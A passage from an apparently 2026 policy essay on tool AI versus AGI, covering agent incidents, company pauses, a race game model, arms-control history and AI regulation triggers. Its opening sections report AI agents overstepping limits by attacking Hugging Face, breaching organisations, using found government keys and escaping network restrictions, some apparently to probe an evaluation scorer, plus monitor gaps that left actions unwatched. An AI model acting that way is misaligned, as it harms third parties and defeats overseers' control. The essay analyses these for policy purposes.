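The incidents of 2026 are better evidence about control because they involved real systems and barriers. The most serious was the attack on Hugging Face in July, which began in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation. METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

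A tool could have proposed the attack, but a person would have had to read the plan to break into another company and then carry it out. People would also have had to pass along any messages between the agents. This is the clearest case in which using AI only as a tool would have prevented the harm, although people can't evaluate agents without running some.

Anthropic also disclosed that Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, Anadolu Agency reported in July. A tool would again have needed a person to carry out the breach, but requiring a person to act doesn't help if that person makes the same mistake as the model. Testers who wrongly believed that the targets were part of the exercise might have gone ahead.

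Other incidents did less damage. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that OpenAI agents searching federal websites over the summer had gone beyond their tasks. At the Department of Education, they found developer keys that gave access to government data, though they gathered only public information. In another case, they took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. The AI evaluator Transluce said that agents that appeared to be OpenAI's had also tried and failed to hack into an Education Department website, but OpenAI has not confirmed this.

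Most people would still call an AI with web search a tool, and it could have come across the keys, since searching means fetching pages. But it would have needed a person's agreement to use the keys or post the information. Some people would have agreed, because the information was all public.

The last case began on 20 September, when a research model in training was supposed to be searching an offline copy of the web for information about a person. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, the search returned irrelevant results, and the model found a gap in its network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. In arguing that the run was safe, OpenAI had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

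If the model had only suggested searches for a person to run, it could not have made the connection itself. But a tired reviewer might well have approved one more search, since it would look harmless to anyone who didn't know it crossed a boundary. IANS also reports that the training process had correctly penalised the behaviour. OpenAI still decided not to resume training that model.

In all of these cases, people lost the power to refuse an action beforehand but could still stop the agents afterwards. These cases are therefore evidence that agents can get past the barriers around them, and weaker evidence for Aguirre's prediction that people will be unable to shut advanced systems down. They also don't show how often agents break their limits. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations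 about unauthorised activity by its agents by late October, but nobody has published the number of tasks that went as intended.

### OpenAI stops its models from acting

After the September incident, OpenAI stopped the affected run and then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a finished model. "Tool-use" here means a model using tools of its own, such as a browser or a program that runs code, which is almost the opposite of "tool AI". As worded, the pause still let people ask the models questions and read the answers, so OpenAI stopped running its most capable models as agents but still allowed them to run as tools.

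OpenAI had set a similar limit before. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for runs that could execute code. In August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explained that the company had also slowed the scaling of its models, partly by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks, because its monitoring and containment had to stay ahead of the risks.

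These decisions counter critics' claim that nobody can separate tools from agents in practice. OpenAI separated them by what the software around a model allowed it to do, without needing a different model. But the phrase "defined broadly" suggests that the separation was difficult. The broad definition includes both a calculator and a web search, and a narrow one would have invited arguments about which tools counted.

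OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference on 1 October, 11 days after its September pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That description suggests that the pause mainly covered OpenAI's own research and not its customers' agents. The company tightened its security during the pause, and its models resumed training without internet access.

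To test the new barriers, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out. They escaped from some of their restricted environments and reached the live internet, using flaws that OpenAI then fixed. The Tribune quotes the company as saying it found no easy way for agents to reach the internet and hide this from its monitors. But The Straits Times reports that earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another group that evaluates AI safety, had found a weakness that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI said it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups said they had not verified this.

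OpenAI therefore treated the tool-only arrangement as a safe fallback while it repaired its barriers, and it expects to pause again as other problems emerge. This is a more modest use of tools than Aguirre proposes, since the company always meant to return to agents. OpenAI also chose when the pause began, what it covered and when it ended. *Who Can Say No?* points out that each company can slow only its own work.

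## Whether competition makes AGI inevitable

Competition can give every developer a strong reason to build AGI without making AGI inevitable. Many people conclude that it is inevitable because a company that stops at tools cannot make its rivals stop, and so will give them the advantage. But the strength of each developer's reason to build AGI depends on how dangerous AGI is and on what that developer expects the others to do.

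### A race between two builders

Suppose two countries each choose between stopping at tools and building AGI. If both stop, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one builds, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both build, each gets 2. Each AGI project also has a probability *p* of causing a disaster that leaves both countries with 0, and the two risks are independent. One country's expected payoffs are then:

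| | Rival stops at tools | Rival builds AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at tools | 3 | 1 − *p* |
| Build AGI | 4(1 − *p*) | 2(1 − *p*)² |

If the rival stops, building is better when 4(1 − *p*) is more than 3, or when *p* is below 0.25. If the rival builds, building is better when *p* is below 0.5.

So when *p* is below 0.25, each country does better by building, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither did. At *p* = 0.1, each expects 1.62 if both race and 3 if both stop. When *p* is above 0.5, each does better by stopping, and they don't need a treaty. In between, each does best by matching the other.

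In that middle range, a country's choice depends on how much it trusts its rival. At *p* = 0.3, stopping is better only if the country thinks the rival is at least 58% likely to stop too. At *p* = 0.4, that threshold falls to 17%.

Inspections can make restraint possible even when *p* is low. Suppose the countries agree to stop and *p* is 0.1. A country that cheats undetected expects 3.6, but only 1.62 if the other finds out early enough to build as well. Cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below about 30%.

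People who agree about the incentives can therefore disagree about inevitability. Someone who puts *p* at 5% will expect a race if they think hidden projects are undetectable, but may not if they trust inspectors to find them. Someone who puts *p* at 60% will not expect a race either way.

The real race has more than two participants, which makes trust harder. If five companies each have an independent 90% chance of keeping an agreement, the chance that all five keep it is only 59%. A national law can bind every company in one country, but it doesn't solve the problem of competitors in other countries.

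### Tegmark's case against racing

Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and president of the Future of Life Institute, calls the AGI race a suicide race. The winner of an ordinary arms race controls the weapons, but Tegmark thinks nobody knows how to control a system vastly smarter than people, so the first country to build one would lose along with everyone else. In his view, even leaders who fear a rival's dictatorship more than extinction should not build AGI until someone has a convincing plan for controlling it. They could keep competing with tools they do control, and the threat of nuclear retaliation would still deter either side from trying to conquer the other.

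In the game, Tegmark's view implies that *p* is above 0.5, so governments that believed him would stop out of self-interest. One objection is that losing the race could be as bad as a disaster. If the payoff for being the only country without AGI falls from 1 to 0, a country whose rival builds AGI does better by building it too, at any *p* below 1. Tegmark can answer that a rival unable to control its AGI couldn't use it to rule anyone. The objection is therefore strongest for people who think AGI is controllable enough to serve a dictator but still dangerous.

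Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, gave several other replies in a debate with Tegmark, reproduced in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. A 2025 statement from Tegmark's institute prompted the debate by calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public wants it.

Ball and Tegmark disagreed most sharply about the danger. When asked for his probability of doom, Ball said 0.01%, though he later wrote that he had made the number up on the spot because he doesn't take the concept seriously. Tegmark thought disaster was very likely if AI continues without a regulator.

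Ball also argued that a law would have to define superintelligence and would probably forbid useful systems. He expected that by about 2030 an AI might have solved the open problems of mathematics and surpassed every lawyer and programmer, without posing the dangers Tegmark fears. Tegmark replied that a law needn't define superintelligence. It could require a company to convince independent experts that the benefits outweighed the harms, as with new medicines. Ball objected that nobody can prove a negative, and that aviation regulators check parts and procedures instead of demanding proof that a plane won't crash. Tegmark agreed. By then they were discussing how to write a workable law rather than whether one was possible, and he suggested that regulators ask for something measurable, such as the average number of flight hours between failures.

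Two of Ball's objections are harder to answer. He argued that researchers can't find out whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it, so a ban would leave that work to one approved group, perhaps a global cartel. He also doubted that enough countries would cooperate. In the game, the danger of a cartel lowers the value of stopping together. If that value were only 2, building would be better at any *p* below 0.5, whatever the rival did.

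### Technologies that people held back

Scientists and governments have restrained powerful technologies before, with mixed results.

| Case | What they agreed | Could they check? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing, 1974 | Biologists postponed some experiments until they had safety rules | Partly: few laboratories had the skills, and many relied on public grants | Researchers largely complied, and resumed work under rules drawn up from 1975 |
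| Biological weapons, 1972 | Countries renounced them by treaty | No: the treaty provided for no routine inspections | The Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme |
| Spread of nuclear weapons, 1968 | Most countries promised not to acquire them | Yes: inspectors track nuclear material | Nine countries have them, far fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared by the 1970s |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy theirs | Yes: inspectors visited bases | They destroyed almost 2,700 missiles, but the United States left in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating |

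Inspections helped but were not enough by themselves. North Korea joined the nuclear treaty, then withdrew and built a bomb. Restraint also lasted longer when the parties gave up little or got something in return. The biologists paused some experiments for months, and the two superpowers kept plenty of other missiles. West Germany and Japan could do without nuclear weapons partly because the United States promised to defend them. Good AI tools might similarly help countries do without AGI.

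AI differs from these cases in ways that mostly make restraint harder. AI companies have millions of customers who want better products, which missile makers did not. A trained model is a file that someone can copy, and the same data centre can serve a chat assistant or train an AGI, much as one laboratory can make vaccines or weapons. But training the most advanced models requires enormous data centres and chips that few companies can make. Inspectors could probably find the data centres more easily than they could determine what the chips were being used for.

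The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* recommends using decades of arms-control experience to design checks that work between rivals who have little trust in each other. The historical cases support that advice, but they don't show that anyone can design such checks for AI.

### Calls for a slower pace

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. According to IFP, a US think tank, they asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, but didn't ask their employers to stop.

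Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took up the idea in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

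He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The first step is meant to address the problem of trust in the game, since rivals have little reason to believe a promise nobody can check. Anthropic immediately committed to that step.

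Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, an unusually quick response. This is evidence that they saw a shared interest in slowing down, though a company gives up nothing until it delays something.

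Amodei doesn't want to stop at tools. In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not get there first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that bound everyone. The answer matters because only the first reason is about competition. If Amodei would still build AGI after every rival had credibly stopped, he is building it partly because he wants to.

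Mowshowitz also reports that companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because the companies are protecting trade secrets. Inspectors of AI projects in rival countries would face a worse version of this problem.

### How much of a lead the United States can spend

Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind. On simple assumptions, if US companies worked at half speed for a year while Chinese companies kept up their full speed, the US would lose six months, which is all or nearly all of its lead.

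But ChinaTalk doubts that China would keep up its pace if US companies slowed down. Chinese companies train on the outputs of US models and copy methods that US companies have already proven. Without this help they would be 13 to 14 months behind, and a US slowdown would give them less of it. ChinaTalk expects that limiting US companies' computing power, or their use of AI for research, would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it. Waiting longer to release finished models would probably preserve the lead.

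If this is right, the United States could slow down somewhat without China's agreement. But that wouldn't mean the United States could stop at tools indefinitely, because China could eventually build AGI without anyone to follow.

It is also unclear how large a lead Americans would consider enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy, says nobody she asked in Washington could give her a number. She thinks the worry is largely psychological, because people mistake China's ambitions for achievements and wrongly see its advantages in other areas as signs that it is about to catch up.

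A race to build a technology can continue after the original reason for it is gone. The United States began its atomic bomb project largely because it feared Germany would build one first. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project in late 1944 after learning that Germany had abandoned its own effort, but nearly all his colleagues stayed and the work continued.

The competition is real even if Qian's argument is right. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that democracies must lead in AI so that authoritarian governments don't set the rules for it. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the related belief that whoever reaches AGI first wins everything. In the game, that belief raises the payoff for building alone and lowers the payoff for being left behind, so it makes a race more likely whether or not it is true.

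### What companies have delayed

Companies slowed some of their work in 2026, even though doing so put them at some disadvantage. After OpenAI's 11-day pause, Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next flagship model from November to January. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that no security incident prompted the delay of at least six weeks, and that Anthropic is using the time to strengthen cybersecurity and alignment.

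Anthropic now also waits 14 days after training each new model before using it in capability research for the next one, and it is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. It took these steps within weeks of a stock-market listing that raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), so new shareholders didn't prevent the delay.

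These decisions are evidence against the crudest form of the inevitability claim, that no company in a race can hold back. They are weak evidence that companies could hold back for long. METR's recent measurements show time horizons doubling about every four months, so a six-week delay is about a third of a doubling. UA.News notes that smaller research projects continue during the delay and will make up for some of it. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei presents the measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, and thinks self-regulation isn't enough because one company that refuses could endanger everyone. He wants a law that binds all the leading developers.

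A few hours after his essay, OpenAI published its own proposal, which suggested flexible limits on how far superintelligence could surpass people. Both companies are therefore arguing about how fast to approach systems beyond AGI.

### Washington and Beijing

The US government could change the terms of competition for American companies but has so far declined to slow them down. At a summit in Shenzhen in November, President Trump said the United States opposes "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, his preferred word for AI in general. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that he also called the technology "almost completely good" but said people had to watch it. His administration has backed a voluntary accord, which Amodei says encourages steps similar to embedded evaluators.

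This refusal is a political choice and could change. Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for an urgent pause, and Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, as Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* notes. Trump could still veto what they pass.

In September, the U.S. and Chinese governments did at least agree to hold regular exchanges on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which give the dialogue different names but otherwise nearly match.

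In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says that before the channel can be useful, each government would have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. They would likely use the channel if an AI agent from one country broke into computers in the other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the two countries can agree on, because China is near enough to the US in AI to believe it can catch up.

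Before the November summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would also cover good practice in testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Afterwards, he said Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the summit includes this agreement.

None of these agreements limits the development of AGI, and a channel for reporting accidents can't reveal a hidden project. But the channel could give officials practice in exchanging sensitive information, which they would need to do for any later inspections. IFP recommends using the dialogue to prepare ways of verifying limits on AI research, which would matter more in the game than another declaration of shared concern.

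### Who benefits from calling AGI inevitable

The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, regards inevitability as partly a sales pitch. It argues that talk of AGI lends a "veneer of inevitability" to the industry's plans by suggesting that if one company doesn't build it, another will. This gives investors a reason to keep paying for data centres and governments an excuse not to deal with the harm that existing AI does. The institute says that people who warn of extinction also help the companies by making their products sound all-powerful.

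It compares today's race to the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, on which the US government spent a billion dollars, partly out of fear of Japan. The programme failed by its own standards, a reminder that countries can race towards a goal they can't reach. However, AI systems now do far more than that programme achieved.

A claim can serve a company's interests and still be true, so the institute's argument doesn't refute inevitability, but it does explain why the claim deserves more scrutiny when it comes from people raising money. The claim also calls for care because enough talk of inevitability could cause the predicted race. In the game, when *p* is between 0.25 and 0.5, a country that becomes convinced its rival will build AGI should build it too.

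In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei calls belief in inevitable doom false and self-fulfilling, but he describes humanity's passage through powerful AI as "both turbulent and inevitable". Believing that this passage is inevitable can also be self-fulfilling, especially when the head of a leading AI company believes it.

Other critics want to change what companies compete to build. A comment in *Nature* on 21 August 2026 called for "pro-worker" AI. Competition alone doesn't rule this out, because companies also compete to build tools that make people better at their jobs, and governments can use taxes, research grants and their own purchases to influence which products are most profitable.

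## What each answer implies for regulation

A legislature that wants to permit AI tools and restrict AGI has to tie its rules to something an inspector can check. It could look at how much computation went into training a model, how well the model does on tests, how freely it acts, what people use it for, or what harm it causes. Each criterion assumes something different about what separates a tool from an AGI, and each leaves companies a different way to avoid the rules.

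### Training compute

Most current laws on advanced models start from a compute threshold, set in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic operations used to train a model. Such thresholds are based on the assumption that models trained with more computation are more capable and more dangerous, whether people use them as tools or as agents.

| Law | Models covered | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
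|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Models that can do a wide range of distinct tasks | Document the model, summarise its training data, respect copyright | In force since August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | Presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | Also test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | The same |
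| California's SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ FLOP, with the heaviest duties for developers earning over $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework, report on each new model, report critical incidents, usually within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Largely follows California's thresholds | Similar, but with 72 hours to report an incident | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

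None of these duties begins because a system acts autonomously, but the EU and California rules both mention autonomy. The European Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk, and must consider, among other factors, the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can use. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that carries out a major cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or that evades its developer's control. A large developer must plan for such behaviour only if the model has already passed the compute threshold.

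The White House accord has no trigger of this kind. Six companies signed it in September 2026, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reported. They agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but the accord is voluntary and has no legal force.

A developer can get under a compute threshold by training more efficiently. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given performance fell 2.5-fold each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need 10²⁵ in about two and a half years. A developer can also train a small model on a large one's answers, or have a model use more computation when it answers, which adds nothing to the training total. EU law closes part of this loophole by counting the computation used to produce artificial training data.

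### Measured capability

Lawmakers could instead set a threshold for what a model can do. This fits the definitions of AGI that rest on breadth and skill, and it would catch an efficient model that a compute threshold missed. EU law partly takes this approach, because 10²⁵ FLOP only creates a presumption that a model has "high-impact capabilities", which its developer can try to rebut. California requires large developers to publish the capability thresholds they use to judge catastrophic risk, but lets them choose those thresholds. Developers know their models best, but they also have a reason to choose thresholds that their next model won't reach.

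The choice of harness can determine whether a law covers a model. A law that applied to any model scoring above 80% on ARC-AGI-3 would have covered GPT-6 Astra with the second harness, but not with the ARC Prize Foundation's standard one. A company could therefore avoid the law by submitting its model with a poor harness, or by training it to do badly on the kind of questions inspectors ask. Inspectors would have to use their own harnesses and keep improving them.

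### Autonomy

A rule triggered by autonomy assumes that tools and agents differ mainly in how people deploy them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* supports this approach by treating autonomy as a design decision, separate from the system's capability. It defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs the work throughout, while an observer can only watch and press an emergency stop. A legislature could exempt systems at the operator level and require safeguards at the approver and observer levels.

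Privacy law already contains triggers of this kind. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts significant decisions about people that rest "solely" on automated processing. In 2023, the EU's highest court applied this rule to a German agency that calculated credit scores, which a bank used in deciding whether to lend. The court ruled that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it, even if a person at the bank makes the final decision.

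California's privacy regulations include a more detailed test of human involvement. From January 2027, businesses must follow it when they use automated systems for significant decisions such as lending and hiring. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The rules do not cover an agent that edits code or searches a government website, but lawmakers could extend the test.

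The easiest way to evade a rule requiring human approval is to make the approval meaningless. A company can ask its customers to approve "pay this month's invoices" instead of each payment, and users can write a short script that accepts every request. Regulators could ask for evidence of how many planted errors reviewers catch, which is harder to fake than a record of clicks. A developer can also sell the model alone and leave the customer to add the harness, the software that lets the model act autonomously, so a rule on autonomy has to cover whoever deploys the system.

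### Field of use

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems depend on what a system is used for, such as screening job applicants, grading students or assessing who qualifies for credit. This approach is based on the assumption that danger comes from the task. It works well for narrow systems but less well for a general model, which has no particular task until someone gives it one.

The Act still allows for something like Karnofsky's distinction. A system in a listed field can avoid the high-risk category if it only prepares material for a human assessment or improves work that a person has already finished. This gives companies a reason to describe a system as preparatory even when its users follow it nearly every time. They can also leave the listed field out of the system's intended purpose. If a customer then uses a general system for a high-risk purpose, the Act makes the customer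 responsible for the provider's duties, though a small firm may not know how to fulfil them.

Some harms depend on the field in which an AI tool is used and very little on its autonomy. Companion chatbots only talk to their users, but since January 2026 a California law, SB 243, has required their operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

### Harm done

Courts can apply liability law without a theory of what separates tools from AGI. If a product injures someone, a court decides who should pay, and companies consider that risk in advance when deciding how much care to take. The Center for Humane Technology's *A Framework for Incentivizing Responsible Artificial Intelligence Development and Use* would treat "inherently dangerous AI" as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. This category includes the most capable models and those in high-risk uses.

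Autonomy can make liability harder to prove. In a negligence case, courts ask whether the defendant should have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred, and a developer may argue that nobody could have foreseen an agent's plan. An article published by the Institute for Law & AI proposes that US courts use clear categories that favour the injured person to decide whether a developer owes a duty of care. Courts would still examine the facts closely when deciding whether the developer was careless and whether that carelessness caused the injury, to keep liability within limits.

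Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has prevented companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The injured person must still prove the rest of the case. In the EU, a new product liability directive covers software, including AI, on the market after 9 December 2026, and makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defects without proof of carelessness. But the EU withdrew a separate AI Liability Directive and postponed its high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028. AIhub calls this a regulatory retreat as companies are deploying more agents.

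The main limit on liability is that a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $5 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $50 billion in harm. The expected harm is $500 million, but the expected cost to the company is at most $50 million, so it has a reason to spend only a tenth as much on prevention as it should. A developer can make this worse by putting its riskiest product in a subsidiary with few assets. Compulsory insurance would help with moderate harms, but no insurer could cover the largest ones. Liability also can't be enforced after a catastrophe that destroys the courts.

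### Aguirre's proposal

Aguirre combines nearly all of these triggers. He wants governments to measure and cap computation, raise liability for the most dangerous combinations of abilities, and base licensing requirements on risk. His March 2025 figures cover both the computation used to train a model and the speed at which it runs.

| Rule | Total computation | Speed while running |
|---|---|---|
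| Company must report to a regulator | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁸ FLOP per second |
| Highest level at which a small model can avoid the stricter liability | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP per second |
| Cap | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP per second |

About 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips together reach the reporting speed, and they would take nearly four months to perform 10²⁵ operations. No company had used 10²⁷ operations to train a model when Aguirre wrote. Training runs have grown since, so a government adopting his figure now would first have to check whether it would ban models already on sale.

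His cap applies to all the computation behind an answer, including the training of every model that contributed to it and of any larger model whose outputs trained one of them. Suppose two models each took 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Either may answer questions alone, but if one writes a plan and passes it to the other, the result has at least 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP behind it and exceeds the cap. The cap therefore covers the patchwork of cooperating agents that a limit on single models would miss.

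The count restarts when a person makes a significant change to what goes into the next model. This gives companies a reason to keep people involved, but also a reason to have someone merely reword a paragraph between one model and the next. Aguirre doesn't define "significant", and most of the rule's effect on groups of agents would depend on that definition.

Liability would be greater for systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. Their developers would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for harm even if they took reasonable care. Liability would also be joint and several, so an injured person could collect the full amount from any company responsible for the system, and the companies would then divide the cost among themselves. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases,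 and a judge could order a halt to dangerous training.

A developer could return to ordinary liability, based on fault, by showing that its system is small, weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. These exemptions are meant to make tools the cheaper product to build. Aguirre expects the liability rules to work sooner than detailed regulation, which would arrive in tiers:

| Tier | System | Before training | Before deployment |
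|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on the use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Government approval of a safety and security plan | Guarantees of control, including an off-switch that nobody can remove |
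| 4 | Above either compute cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A safety case is a documented argument that a system's risks are acceptably low. For Aguirre, a guarantee of control should include a probability of failure and a reason to believe it. Testing to that standard is demanding. A tester who wants 95% confidence that an agent misdirects fewer than one payment in 10,000 needs about 30,000 trial payments without a mistake. For one in a million, the number rises to about three million, and the trials would have to include the tricks that criminals use. This is why Aguirre also hopes for mathematical proofs that a system has certain properties, such as a working off-switch. Programmers can produce such proofs for short programs, but not yet for large AI models.

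To enforce the caps, he would rely on the few companies that make advanced chips. Chips could be designed not to join a large cluster without permission, or to stop working when their licence to compute ran out. They could also reveal their approximate location. If a chip's reply to a signal arrives within a millisecond, the chip can be no more than 150 kilometres from the sender, because signals can't travel faster than light. The United States would begin by asking companies to halt any training run above the cap, and could lift this pause if other countries refused to take similar steps. Within about a year it would require registration and controls on chips. An international agency like the one that inspects nuclear material would follow, and would face the problem of verification between rivals.

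Aguirre concedes that better algorithms and cheaper chips will gradually weaken the caps. His definition of autonomy creates a more immediate problem. A system counts as strongly autonomous if people can "easily" make it carry out long tasks without much oversight, and it is passive only if it stays so "even under modest modification". Adding a harness is a modest modification, so many of today's best chat assistants are already strongly autonomous by this test. Since they are also general and expert at many tasks, they could fall into tier 3. His definitions therefore account for the critics' argument, but they leave fewer products in the class he wants to encourage.

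### The Pro-Human AI Declaration and A Better Path

Aguirre's campaign later gained a much wider coalition. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, published in March 2026, has been signed by 313 organisations and more than 900 people, including Yoshua Bengio, former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that people can do it "safely and controllably".

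The ban covers superintelligence but not AGI, so on this point the Declaration is narrower than Aguirre's essay. Another clause requires independent review, before development starts, of "highly autonomous" systems whose controllability isn't obvious. The Declaration doesn't define "superintelligence" or "highly autonomous", or specify who would judge whether a consensus exists. Signatories as far apart as Bannon and Rice can agree on the principle partly because nobody has defined its limits yet.

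The Declaration's website also includes a survey of 1,004 likely US voters, described in the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026). In the survey, 69% agreed with the clause on superintelligence and 9% disagreed. Given a choice between two visions of AI, 80% preferred one with humans in charge and 10% preferred fast progress with light rules. The institute did not say who commissioned the poll. The institute has an interest in the result, since it signed the Declaration, and Aguirre is its chief executive.

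The wording probably increased support for the popular vision, which combined human control with privacy, protection for children and accountable companies, and mentioned no drawback, such as slower medical research. But the margins are too large for wording to explain easily, and 73% of Trump voters and 89% of Harris voters chose this vision. According to the Center for AI Safety, voters in November's midterm elections also favoured candidates who back AI regulation, though people vote on many issues at once.

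In May, Aguirre followed the Declaration with *A Better Path for AI*, a series of essays on how to put it into practice. An announcement reposted by Donline (2026), a small computer consultancy that signed the Declaration, lists the series' main parts: a framework that ties responsibility to autonomy, oversight that increases with capability and risk, limits on computation that would block superintelligence, and a picture of competitive Tool AI. These parts closely resemble the 2025 proposal, but the series adds a wider account of the problem. In Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, Aguirre describes races for users' attention and emotional attachment as well as for automation and superintelligence. The races for attention and attachment can do harm through a product that takes no action, so the series can't rely on autonomy alone.

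### One model sold in two forms

Suppose a large American company trains a general model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It sells the model as a chat assistant that only answers in text, and as an agent that can read and send a customer's email and make payments from their account. The two products use identical weights.

| Rule | Chat assistant | Agent with email and payments |
|---|---|---|
| EU, California and New York compute thresholds | Covered | Covered in the same way |
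| A capability threshold | Depends on the test | May score higher, because of the harness |
| California's rules on automated decisions | Apply if a business lets its answers decide, for example, who gets a loan | The same, but a business is more likely to leave people out |
| EU high-risk rules | Apply if the product is for a listed use | The same |
| Aguirre's compute cap | Below it, but the company must report | The same, unless other models' work pushes the total over the cap |
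| Aguirre's strict liability | Applies unless the company proves the model passive or controllable | Applies unless the company proves the agent controllable |
| The Declaration's review clause | Unlikely to apply | Applies if the agent counts as highly autonomous and hard to control |

Suppose a fraudster, posing as a supplier, emails an office manager an invoice for $40,000 with new bank details. The manager pastes the email into the chat assistant, which identifies it as genuine, so the manager pays. In another office, the agent reads the same email overnight and pays the invoice on its own. Both firms lose $40,000 because the same model made the same mistake.

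The compute thresholds don't distinguish between these cases, but liability law probably does. In the manager's case, the company will argue that the manager had the last word and could have telephoned the supplier. In the agent's case, nobody in the office saw the payment, and in California the company can't defend itself by blaming the agent's autonomy. It can still argue that the customer gave the agent too much access.

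A permissions rule that required a person to approve any payment over $500, or any spending beyond $2,000 a day, would have prevented most of the damage. Such a rule doesn't require anyone to decide whether the product is a tool or an AGI. It also limits the work of review, because people would check only the payments large enough to be worth their time. The limit has to cover totals as well as single payments, because a fraudster could otherwise send 80 small invoices.

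Banks could enforce the limit by giving agents their own login, with fewer permissions than the account holder's. Email is harder to limit because a harmful message can cost nothing to send. A provider could restrict how many strangers an agent writes to in a day, which would hinder mass fraud but wouldn't stop an agent from sending one convincing lie.

### Open weights

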